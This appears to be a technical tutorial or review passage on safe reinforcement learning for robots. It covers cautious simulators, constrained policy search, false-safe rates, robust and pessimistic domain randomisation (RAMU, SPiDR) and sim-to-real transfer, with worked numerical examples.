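Johansson and colleagues also use an average instead of the worst case. They score each result from 0 (far from failure) to 1 (at the point of failure), weight the scores by how likely each combination is, and accept the plan if the average stays below a tolerance. Suppose combinations with a total probability of 5% score 1 and all the others score 0.1. The average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot would go ahead despite an estimated 5% chance of reaching the point of failure, whereas a worst-case test would reject the plan.

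An average makes sense if the designer accepts some risk, and it avoids rejecting nearly everything when the uncertainty is wide. But a simulator that uses one isn't cautious in Pecka and colleagues' sense. In borderline cases, Johansson and colleagues' method lets the robot make a safe probing movement to learn more about the object, which narrows the range, and then repeat the test.

### Why not learn the model from data?

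Pecka and colleagues built on an algorithm that learns its model of the robot from real rollouts, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They replaced this model with a physics simulator because they considered it difficult to guarantee anything about a model built only from data, with no knowledge of the underlying physics. However, they can't easily update the simulator with new measurements.

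Schreiter et al. (2015) were more optimistic about learned models. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, they used a Gaussian process to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tested the method on balancing an inverted pendulum, a much simpler system than a tracked robot on rubble.

Pecka's thesis proposal, *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why a cautious simulator is attractive for rescue work. Most suitable methods need a precise model, but a robot in unknown surroundings may not be able to build one from its sensor data. A cautious simulator can be imprecise, as long as its errors lead it to reject safe policies rather than accept unsafe ones.

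### Recovering states that the simulator wrongly rejects

The more pessimistic a simulator is, the more safe behaviour it rejects. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* (Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda, 2015) proposes a way to recover some of that behaviour by classifying states rather than whole policies. A cautious simulator, possibly with some hand-labelled examples, provides a "core" of safe states. The method then trains a classifier to extend this core to safe states that the simulator misses.

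They use Neyman–Pearson support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. Ordinary training treats both kinds of error alike. The Neyman–Pearson approach puts a cap α on one of them and minimises the other:

minimise P(classified as unsafe, given that the state is safe)

subject to P(classified as safe, given that the state is unsafe) ≤ α

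Suppose a classifier gives each state a score and passes those above a threshold. With invented numbers for 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe states, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Unsafe states passed | Safe states rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 500 | 501 |

A classifier that minimises total errors uses a threshold of 0.5 and passes 8% of the unsafe states. Capping that share at 1% requires a threshold of at least 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 would be safer but would reject another 320 safe states, so the Neyman–Pearson rule gives a threshold of 0.7.

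The idea fits the problem well because the designer can directly cap the number of unsafe states that may go undetected. But a cap above zero doesn't meet the strict definition of caution, which allows none.

If the simulator is cautious, a designer can trust it when it passes a state, but the states it rejects include both safe and unsafe ones. Telling these apart requires more than the simulator's labels, such as examples labelled by hand or a rejected state's resemblance to states that passed.

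It is also hard to check that the classifier stays within the cap. To show with 95% confidence that it passes at most 1% of unsafe states, the designer would need about 300 states known to be unsafe, and the classifier would have to reject all of them. Identifying these states by trying them on the robot would cause the damage the method is supposed to prevent.

The 2016 experiment did without the classifier and used the simulator's verdict directly.

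### Searching over whole policies

Pecka and colleagues searched for the six numbers that define the pallet policy using Constrained REPS, their algorithm that adds constraints to relative entropy policy search (REPS).

The algorithm uses two levels of policy. The upper level is a probability distribution over the six numbers. Each set of six drawn from it defines a lower-level policy, which is a policy in the sense used so far. The algorithm explores by drawing different policies for different rollouts, but each policy stays fixed and always chooses the same action in the same state. This makes testing in advance much more useful, because the engineer can simulate exactly the policy that the robot will run.

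Let ω be the six numbers, R(ω) the reward of the rollout and S(ω) its safety, which is 1 or 0. The current distribution is q, and the algorithm looks for a new distribution p that solves:

maximise Σ p(ω) R(ω)

subject to

- Σ p(ω) log[p(ω) / q(ω)] ≤ ε
- Σ p(ω) (1 − S(ω)) ≤ δ
- Σ p(ω) = 1

The first condition limits how far the distribution can move in one update. Like CPO's trust region, it bounds a KL divergence, but between distributions over whole policies instead of over actions. The next condition allows at most a share δ of the policies to be unsafe. The last one makes the probabilities add up to 1.

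In the full version, the distribution can also depend on a *context*, such as the height of the obstacle, which adds another condition. Pecka and colleagues didn't use the context, to keep the experiment simple. The algorithm can also handle several constraints, including limits on joint angles. Breaking a joint limit is rarely dangerous, because motor drivers usually stop the joint before it reaches an impossible position, but trying many impossible positions slows learning.

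In the formula, δ is the largest permitted *unsafe* share of policies, but the accompanying text describes it as the smallest permitted *safety* and gives values such as 0.8. Putting 0.8 into the formula would allow up to 80% of the policies to be unsafe. The experiments use the text's definition, since Pecka and colleagues set the value to 0 to switch the constraint off. A safety level of 0.8 therefore means δ = 0.2 in the formula, or at most one unsafe policy in five.

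### How the algorithm weights what it has tried

The problem has a simple solution. The algorithm gives each policy it has tried a weight proportional to

exp[(R(ω) − λ(1 − S(ω))) / η]

A safe policy gets a weight of exp(R/η), and an unsafe one gets exp((R − λ)/η). The multiplier λ is the penalty for being unsafe, like the Lagrange multiplier described earlier, although Pecka and colleagues use a different letter. The parameter η controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. When η is small, a few of the best policies get almost all the weight.

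Suppose η is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. A safe crossing with a reward of 0.80 gets a weight of e⁸, and an unsafe one with a reward of 0.90 gets e⁷, so the safe one counts about 2.7 times as much. Without the penalty, the unsafe one would get e⁹ and count about 2.7 times as much as the safe one.

The designer chooses the limits ε and δ. After every batch of rollouts, the algorithm uses them to calculate λ and η by solving a convex problem with only a few unknowns, which is easy to do. As in CPO, it calculates the penalty from scratch each time instead of adjusting it gradually.

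In a toy example with a single number ω, the reward is highest at 0 but only values above 0.5 are safe. Pecka and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and variance 0.3, which puts about 36% of them in the safe region on average. They required a safety of 0.6, and weighting the samples moved the distribution away from the highest reward by just enough to meet that constraint, with a safety of 0.6064.

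### Why the search missed its safety target

For the pallet, Pecka and colleagues ran 10 to 30 iterations in the simulator, with about 150 rollouts in each. They report about 2,000 rollouts, which is around 13 iterations at that rate. But the policy they took to the robot came from iteration 29, so that run probably needed more than 4,000 rollouts.

Most of Pecka and colleagues' six constrained runs reached high rewards within about ten iterations. They required a safety of 0.8, but the average safety was usually lower. The constraint applies to the weighted samples, and the algorithm still has to turn these into a new distribution for drawing the next policies. In four of the runs, it fitted a normal distribution, which has a single peak. But there are several quite different ways to cross the pallet safely, and they found that the safe policies formed a very complex pattern.

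Suppose safe values of one number lie near 0.1 and near 0.9, and everything in between is unsafe. All the weighted samples could be safe, but a normal distribution fitted to them would be centred near 0.5, and many of the new draws would be unsafe. The other two runs used importance sampling, which draws new policies according to the weights without assuming a normal distribution. They tended to be safer, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

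The starting point also mattered a lot. One run began close to a local peak in safety and stayed above 0.8, but its reward rose very slowly. The section on choosing a task describes two other runs that Pecka and colleagues tried without the safety constraint.

A search that misses a target of 80% safe policies is not enough to protect a robot, since even meeting the target would allow one policy in five to be unsafe.

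### Testing each policy before its real run

The protection comes from a separate check. Before a real run, the algorithm draws a policy from the final distribution and tests it in the simulator. If the simulated rollout is unsafe, the algorithm rejects the policy and draws another, until ten have passed.

Pecka and colleagues argue that missing the search target doesn't endanger the robot and only means drawing more policies. If 80% of the drawn policies pass the simulator, it takes 12 or 13 draws on average to find ten that pass. If only 60% pass, it takes about 17. The extra simulated rollouts take very little computation.

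This reasoning is sound if the simulator never passes an unsafe policy. If it sometimes passes one, the search target matters more than Pecka and colleagues suggest, because it affects how many unsafe policies reach the check.

### Twenty runs on the real robot

The real phase had two iterations of ten policies each. Because the simulated distance might be wrong, the algorithm updated the distribution using the distance the robot actually covered and could not reuse the simulated rollouts. It still used the simulator to judge whether policies were safe.

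| Iteration | Where | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Simulator | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| 30 | Real robot | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 31 | Real robot | 0.85 ± 0.05 |

Pecka and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converged to the best policy for the real robot after two iterations. They add that this policy must be close to the best one in simulation, because the algorithm doesn't allow large changes. The second point doesn't follow, because two small updates will always end near the starting point, wherever the best real policy is. Two batches of ten rollouts are also very few for adjusting six numbers, so it is safer to say that the reward improved than that the algorithm converged.

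Pecka and colleagues also compared the new policy with an earlier controller for the same robot, which was trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning and needed a large amount of hand-labelled data. The earlier controller's reward was a weighted sum that included penalties for steep angles, excessive flipper movement and rough motion. They ran each policy ten times and compared pitch and acceleration. The pitch was essentially the same for both. The earlier controller's reward penalises accelerations above 2 m/s², and they judged from the measured accelerations that the new policy did not produce more dangerous movement.

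This is a good result for a method that needed no labelled data. But it compares two controllers and doesn't test whether the simulator can detect a dangerous policy. A more direct test would compare the simulated and real decelerations of the same policy. Pecka and colleagues don't report such a test or the deceleration at which a landing counts as too hard.

### Was the simulator really cautious?

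Pecka and colleagues say that learning itself was safe "thanks to the cautious simulator", but there are several reasons to doubt that the experiment shows this.

They say that their hand-estimated values have to be precise enough for the simulator to be assumed cautious. But a precise simulator isn't necessarily cautious, because it makes small errors in both directions, and a policy that lands just below the simulated limit may land just above the real one. To make the simulator cautious, they would have to shift the estimates in the dangerous direction, tighten the limit, or test a range of values. They recommend testing a range for very influential parameters, but don't say which parameters they varied at the pallet, if any. A margin is even more important because their physics engine, the Open Dynamics Engine, is designed for fast approximate simulation.

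The number of real runs is also small. Even if none of the 20 rollouts was unsafe, the true share of unsafe policies among those that pass could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Nobody ran the rejected policies on the robot, so the experiment can't show how many of them were safe. Pecka and colleagues also conclude that the simulator doesn't restrict the robot too much, and that the robot can still reach the best safe reward. The rewards were high, but the simulator might have rejected the best safe policy, and the experiment had no way to detect that.

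Pecka and colleagues kept working on the simulator, publishing a paper in 2017 on simulating tracked vehicles quickly and another in 2018 on transferring policies when the simulated sensors are imprecise.

Many researchers now test policies in simulation before running them on a robot, but often without trying to be cautious. *DexDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded demonstrations, is an example. Its policies for a driving robot must first complete 250 trials per method in a two-dimensional simulator, and then ten on the real robot. The simulated movement was calibrated using records of a person driving the robot. The trials vary the robot's starting position by up to 20 cm and its direction by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°), but apparently not the physics. If a policy had no collisions in 250 such trials, its collision rate in the simulator would be below about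 1.2%, at 95% confidence, but its rate on a real floor could be quite different.

### What a small false-safe rate does

Engineers cannot show that a simulator's false-safe rate is exactly zero. Even a small rate can let many unsafe policies reach the robot if many of the tested policies are unsafe.

Suppose a simulator tests 100 policies, 40 of which are unsafe, and passes 5% of the unsafe policies and 70% of the safe ones.

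| | Policies tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 2 |
| Safe | 60 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 44 |

Two of the 44 policies that pass are unsafe, or about 4.5%. If the engineer runs 20 such policies on the robot, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 61%.

In general, if u is the unsafe share before testing, f the false-safe rate and s the share of safe policies that pass, then

unsafe share among passed policies = u × f / (u × f + (1 − u) × s)

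With the same simulator, the result changes a lot with u:

| Unsafe before testing | Unsafe among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 22% |

This is why the constraint on the search matters even though it holds only on average. If Constrained REPS reaches its target and keeps the unsafe share to 20%, the risk is less than half what it would be at 40%. The search constraint and the check before each run both reduce the risk, even when they are imperfect.

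Rejecting too many safe policies also raises the share of unsafe policies among those that pass. If the simulator passes only 20% of the safe policies instead of 70%, 12 safe policies pass along with the two unsafe ones, and the unsafe share rises from 4.5% to 14%. More pessimism makes the robot safer only if it lowers the false-safe rate enough to offset this effect. The Neyman–Pearson classifier could help by passing more of the safe policies, provided that it passes very few additional unsafe ones.

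### How the search can find the simulator's mistakes

The 5% rate applies to a particular set of policies, and the search keeps changing that set, but the calculation treats the rate as a fixed property of the simulator.

Suppose that, of the 44 policies that passed, the 42 safe ones have a reward of 0.80 and the two unsafe ones have a reward of 0.90 because they cross faster and land harder. The simulator has missed the hard landings, so the algorithm adds no penalty. With η fixed at 0.1, each update multiplies the weight of the unsafe policies, relative to the safe ones, by e^(0.10/0.1), or about 2.7.

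| Updates | Unsafe share among passed policies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 49% |

A real search may be slower, because ε limits how far each update can move the distribution and the safe policies improve too. But ε doesn't limit the total movement, so the distribution can still move a long way over 30 updates.

The safety constraint can even make this problem worse, because it steers the search away from the dangerous policies that the simulator detects. If fast crossings earn the most reward and are mostly dangerous, the ones left with a high reward and no penalty are increasingly those where the simulator is wrong. This can happen even if the algorithm isn't designed to exploit errors, because it selects policies with high scores.

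Testing the final policies in the same simulator won't catch these errors, because a simulator that underestimates the force of a landing during the search will underestimate it again in the final test.

Simulators contain errors that a search could find. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines errors in simulated contact between objects. Its detector, SimuGuard, flagged 15.9% of 4,800 episodes from a robot benchmark called RoboLab. About 26% of the flagged episodes had a real contact error, and the detector found about 84% of all such errors. These figures imply that roughly 5% of the episodes contained one. Simple rules did worse. For example, flagging the same share of episodes, chosen by how deeply two solid objects overlapped, found only 34% of the errors. An engineer could use such a detector to discard suspicious rollouts before the search learns from them, although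 most of the discarded rollouts would be sound.

### A second simulator

Using another simulator for the final check helps only if the two simulators make different mistakes, even though the search hasn't adapted to the second one.

*SimVerity* (2026), a study of whether success in simulation survives physical deployment, found no such benefit. It compared two simulators on 160 test cases, and they never disagreed when both produced a verdict. They also wrongly passed the same cases that failed physically. Requiring a pass from both lowered the rate of false-safe errors by 1.25 percentage points, but only because the second simulator runs on a coarser clock and produced no verdict in some cases. This reduced the share of cases with a verdict by 25 percentage points. Declining to judge those cases in the first place might have reduced errors by the same amount.

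This result covers only one pair of simulators, and two that modelled contact very differently might do better. But it shows that agreement between simulators is weak evidence unless someone has checked that their errors differ. *SimVerity* concludes that only results from physical deployment can calibrate the risk.

### Measuring the simulator against the robot

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between the simulator and the hardware instead of assuming that the simulator is cautious. It then adds this gap to the simulator as uncertainty and tests controllers there. The tests give a lower bound on the probability that a controller behaves safely in the uncertain simulator. This bound should carry over to the robot if the measured gap is representative.

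That condition is demanding. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that the conclusions of simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones. An engineer who measures the gap during gentle driving on a laboratory floor learns little about the gap during hard landings. A search that drifts towards unusual movements may also leave the measured range.

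Researchers often judge a simulator by whether it ranks policies in the same order as tests on the real robot do, as the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes. But a simulator can rank policies well and still poorly predict how often they are safe.

The clearest evidence comes from *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three policies for a Franka robot arm in 12 matched combinations of policy and conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts in each. The share of rollouts that completed the task safely in simulation was a good predictor of the share on the real arm (correlation 0.88), but the share that broke a safety rule was not (0.09). Some of the same unsafe behaviour did appear in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer.

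Chance probably accounts for part of the weak correlation. With 30 rollouts, the estimate of a true 20% violation rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between policies would be hard to detect. The simulator also wasn't designed to be cautious. Still, a gate that relies on a simulated violation rate works only if that rate predicts violations on the robot, and in this test it predicted them poorly.

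Low scores in simulation don't prove that a simulator is cautious either. In *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, one policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. Another succeeded in 100% of real trials and 64% of simulated ones. The simulator underestimated how often these policies would complete the task. That doesn't show that it also overestimated damage, because a robot that fails to pick up a plate in simulation may never reach the point where it could break one.

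## Training in simulation so that limits hold on the real robot

The accept-or-reject simulator of 2016 tests a policy after the search has produced it. An engineer can also account for the simulator's errors earlier, while the policy is still learning. The usual starting point is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy across many simulators whose physical parameters, such as friction and mass, are drawn at random. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot.

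The obvious way to add a safety limit is to average over the simulators:

maximise average E[R], subject to average E[C] ≤ d

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can satisfy this condition in simulation and still break the limit on the real robot.

### Why the average can hide a breach

Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, and each simulator draws its braking rate uniformly from between 1.6 and 2 m/s². A policy that starts braking 1.2 m from the wall needs at least 1.67 m/s² to stop in time, so it crashes in about one simulator in six. This is within a budget that allows an average of 0.2 crashes per run. But the real robot drives on one floor, and if that floor allows only 1.6 m/s², the robot hits the wall on every run.

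The average can also be wrong because all the simulators make the same mistake. As and colleagues construct an example in which the robot chooses once between two actions, which we can picture as two routes. Each route may lead to a place where the robot earns reward and incurs cost at every step. With their error parameter set to 0.1, the probabilities of ending up there are:

| | In every simulator | In reality |
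|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60% | 70% |
| Route B | 50% | 60% |

The budget allows a probability of 60%. The learner takes route A because it earns more reward and is exactly within budget in every simulator. In reality, route A exceeds the budget, and only route B is safe. This happens however small the error is, although a smaller error leads to a smaller excess.

Training in a wider range of simulators doesn't necessarily help a robot stay within its limits. In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter sampled between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car still broke its limit when they tested it in a more realistic simulator.

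Lowering the budget during training is another simple approach. On a real remote-controlled car, training budgets of 7.5 and zero reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the limit. With a budget of zero, the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, the same difficulty Wagner and colleagues describe. A lower budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, even where the simulator is accurate.

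Some of the walking robots described earlier learned with both constraints and domain randomisation. According to As and colleagues, this work, including that of Kim, Oh and colleagues, mainly uses constraints to shape the robot's gait, and checks them in simulation. A real robot may therefore walk well but still exceed its limits.

### Planning for the worst simulator

A *robust CMDP* replaces the averages with worst cases over a chosen set of simulators:

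maximise the lowest E[R] in the set, subject to the highest E[C] in the set ≤ d

The braking policy would fail this test because it crashes on every run in the simulator with the weakest brakes. If the real robot behaves like one of the simulators in the set, a policy that passes the test also keeps its expected cost within budget on the robot.

The difficulty is that the worst simulator for reward may not be the worst for cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy for crossing the pallet performs as follows:

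| Ground | Expected reward | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 0.60 | 1% |
| Grippy | 0.90 | 6% |

The robot makes little progress on slippery ground but lands gently, while on grippy ground it goes faster and lands harder. The robust CMDP assigns this policy a reward of 0.60 and a 6% chance of damage, a combination that occurs on neither surface.

Learning also becomes harder when the reward comes from one simulator and the cost from another, because a Lagrangian learner can no longer subtract the weighted cost from the reward at each step and treat the result as an ordinary reward, as it can with one simulator. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two simulators. Changing the action improves the objective in one simulator but increases the constrained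 cost in the other, so the two gradients cancel and the learner gets stuck even though a better policy exists.

The algorithm sets a target for the objective and measures how far the policy is from meeting the target and each limit. Every update tries to reduce only the largest shortfall, so the algorithm never adds conflicting gradients. An outer search adjusts the target until it finds the best achievable one. The paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP.

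That guarantee was wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, construct a problem with three states, two actions and two possible sets of transition probabilities. A policy that always takes the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while one that always takes the first has a cost of 0.1. But every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps stays there. The problem has no separate safety constraint, so minimizing the worst-case cost can trap the learner on its own.

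They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard in general. This holds even if the worst transition can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption that makes many robust problems easier to solve. The 2024 algorithm found policies within the limits in small random test problems, including some where a Lagrangian method failed. It may still be useful in practice, but its original guarantee can't be relied on.

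### Giving bad predictions more weight

Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), from Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoids searching for the worst simulator. It trains in a single environment and creates variations of each recorded step:

varied next state = state + (1 + x) × (recorded next state − state)

In the experiments, x is drawn separately for each part of the state, from the range −0.2 to 0.2. If a joint moved by 10° in training, it moves by 8° to 12° in the variations.

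The algorithm creates five variations of each step, estimates the future cost after each, and sorts the estimates from worst to best. It then takes a weighted average, with weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6% by the paper's formula. If the estimates are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, the learner uses a cost of about 39 instead of the plain average of 30. It treats rewards the same way, giving the most weight to the lowest estimate.

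Queeney and Benosman tested policies on five simulated tasks after changing the simulator's physics. The safety budget allowed 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step rollout. The table shows the share of policies that stayed within budget across all tasks and test conditions, and their average reward and cost relative to ordinary safe learning.

| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
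| Ordinary safe learning, one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, bad predictions weighted more | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, all predictions weighted equally | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| An adversary sometimes chooses the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation helped a lot when the engineer varied the parameter that later changed, and hardly at all when she varied a different one. On a real robot, she may not know which parameter is wrong. RAMU did better even though it didn't use this information, and it doesn't need an adversary that takes dangerous actions during training. One policy in five still exceeded the safety budget.

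Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of its own variations. This guarantee depends on those variations. If the joint moves 15° on the real robot, no reweighting of movements between 8° and 12° will account for it.

### How SPiDR charges for uncertainty

SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization) keeps the average over simulators but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions differ. The penalty is meant to steer the policy away from states where the simulators are unreliable.

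The method starts from an upper bound on the cost in reality:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ × L × M

Here γ is the discount factor, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the robot's state shifts by one unit. M is the discounted sum of the mismatches between simulated and real next states over a simulated rollout, averaged over the simulators. As and colleagues measure the mismatch at each step with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones.

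Suppose γ is 0.99, a shift of 1 cm can change the future cost by up to 0.5, and the simulators are wrong by 0.1 cm at every step. The discounted mismatch adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 cm, so the bound on the real cost is the simulated cost plus 0.99 × 0.5 × 10, or about 5. A policy with a simulated cost of 18 has a real cost of at most 23, within a budget of 25. If the simulators are wrong by 0.2 cm at every step, the bound rises to about 28, which is over the budget, so it no longer shows that the policy is safe.

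Both parts of the bound are sums over the steps of a simulated rollout, so the algorithm can add a penalty for mismatch to the cost of each step, and an ordinary CMDP method can learn from the total. As and colleagues prove that if each penalty covers the largest mismatch of any simulator in the set, every policy that stays within the cost limit in simulation also does so in reality.

Nobody can calculate the true mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the variance of several simulators' predictions:

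charged cost = cost + λ × variance of the predicted next states

Suppose four simulators predict values of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for one part of the robot's state. The mean is 1.0, and the squared differences from it are 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so the variance is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02. With a weight λ of 10, the algorithm adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to the step's cost. If the state has several parts, the algorithm adds up their variances.

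During training, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators for running rollouts, and a further group of n simulators for each of them.
2. In each rollout, let the policy choose an action, and use the main simulator to compute the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Compute the next state from the same starting state and action in each of the n extra simulators.
4. Multiply the variance of these n predictions by λ and add the result to the cost.
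5. Continue the rollout from the main simulator's next state.
6. Train the policy on the finished rollouts with any method for CMDPs, such as a Lagrangian one.

An engineer who already uses domain randomisation only has to add the extra predictions and the penalty. Unlike a lower budget, the penalty varies between states. In a simulated task where a cart must swing a pole up and balance it, the variance was highest when the pole was near upright, where a small push can tip it either way. For a simulated quadruped, the variance rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

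As and colleagues tried between 1 and 128 extra simulators on three simulated tasks. With eight or more, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks, and adding more had little effect on reward. Training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation. A single extra simulator provides no protection, because the variance of one prediction is zero.

### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

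As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The quadruped had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide with each other.

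SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but went far over it in reality. On the car, they also earned less reward because they often drove past the goal. The more cautious SPiDR policies approached it slowly enough to stop. On the quadruped, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward moving from simulation to hardware. The safety result held when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with PPO.

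On the quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This result probably exaggerates the difference between the two ways of handling uncertainty, because RAMU used its default settings and trained in only one simulator. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation. The two methods performed about equally well on the four simulated tasks from a benchmark similar to the one in Queeney and Benosman's study.

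The number of trials is small. A quadruped policy that never fell in ten trials could still have a true fall rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The evidence on average cost is stronger, because SPiDR and domain randomisation differed widely on that measure on both robots.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof that SPiDR is safe applies to a charge based on the true mismatch, but the algorithm uses the variance instead. As and colleagues connect the two with a further result, which holds with high probability for each state and action:

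largest mismatch ≤ C₁ × variance + C₂ × ε + √(C₃ / n) + C₄ / n

The last two terms shrink as the number of extra simulators, n, grows, but the ε term doesn't. It measures how far the real robot's behaviour may lie from the range of behaviour in the simulators, and the proof assumes that it can be bounded. This gap is measured by the KL divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can do something that never happens in any simulator. An engineer therefore has to know that the simulators at least roughly cover the real robot's behaviour before relying on the theorem.

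The weight λ also has to be large enough for the added cost to cover the mismatch. If a state has a variance of 0.001 and needs an added cost of 0.2, λ must be 200. But in the earlier example, where the variance was 0.02, the same weight would add 4 to the cost of a single step. The policy might then avoid a safe and useful movement.

In practice, As and colleagues first choose weights that make the charge about as large as the ordinary cost. They then try the largest weight on the real robot and gradually reduce it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting weight is large enough, the robot is safe from its first trial, and later trials only recover reward. But the theory doesn't specify in advance how large the weight must be. Real trials helped choose the weights in these experiments, so the final policies did not come from simulation alone.

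When the simulators' predictions have zero variance, the penalty is zero however large the weight λ is. In the earlier example, if the simulated pallet can't break, all the simulators may predict the same height for the robot after it climbs on. SPiDR then gives no warning that a real plank might snap. The proof rules this case out by assuming that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. This assumption is mild, according to As and colleagues, because real systems have noise in their movement and sensors.

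Noise can satisfy the assumption without making the penalty more informative. In the paper's two-route example, all the simulators are identical, but their predictions vary because the outcome is random. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for route A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for route B. The penalty is therefore slightly higher for route B, the safe one, although the simulators are equally wrong about both. The variance also depends on units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes its variance 10,000 times larger relative to that of an angle.

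Even so, the simulated race car shows that SPiDR can sometimes handle an effect that every training simulator leaves out. As and colleagues trained the car with a simple model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. One likely reason is that the training simulators' predictions already differed most for fast driving, where tyre forces also matter most. An omission unrelated to the randomised parameters would be harder to handle.

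They also compared the charge with the actual increase in cost between the training and test simulators. The charge covered the increase on all six simulated tasks, though only barely on the humanoid walking task. An engineer can make this comparison for a real robot only after running the policy on it.

Finally, the guarantee limits only *expected* cost, so like any positive CMDP budget it still allows an occasional terrible rollout.

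In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) also train a robust policy in a controlled environment before transferring it. Earlier guarantees of safe transfer assumed that the safety-related physics stayed the same afterwards. Zubia and colleagues allow it to change and prove that the transfer is still safe under what they call mild assumptions.

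### Adding data from the real robot

Measurements from the robot can replace some of these assumptions. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* adds to its simulator a bound on the gap between simulation and hardware that holds with at least a chosen probability. Engineers can use the resulting simulator to design and test controllers, and they need hardware only to measure the gap. The paper demonstrates the method on a quadruped and on the Robotarium, a robotics testbed.

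Such a bound might take dozens of measurements. Suppose an engineer measures 59 stops by the braking robot under representative conditions, and it never goes more than 8 cm further than the simulator predicted. She can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of future stops will exceed the prediction by no more than 8 cm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Adding 8 cm to every simulated stopping distance would account for this gap, but up to one stop in twenty might still go further.

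Real trials can also help choose between policies. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first uses simulation to produce a large, varied collection of policies. The robot then tries one policy per episode. After each trial, the algorithm updates its predictions of each policy's reward and safety, starting from the simulated results. In the paper's experiments, it found high-performing policies within a few minutes of real operation. It can reuse the same collection for different goals.

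SafeAPT makes good use of a roughly accurate simulator. If the simulator overestimates the braking rate, a few stops on the real robot will reveal the error, and the algorithm can switch to a policy that brakes earlier. But SafeAPT is designed to minimise safety violations during these trials, not to rule them out. Its first choices depend mostly on the simulator, so an early trial could still damage the robot.

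The robot can also keep learning after the transfer if it has a cautious policy to fall back on. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to such a policy, known as the prior, before uncertainty about what will happen next grows too large. It calculates how long the robot can wait before it must switch. Because the algorithm has limited information during learning, it may treat some actions that a safe policy would choose as unsafe.

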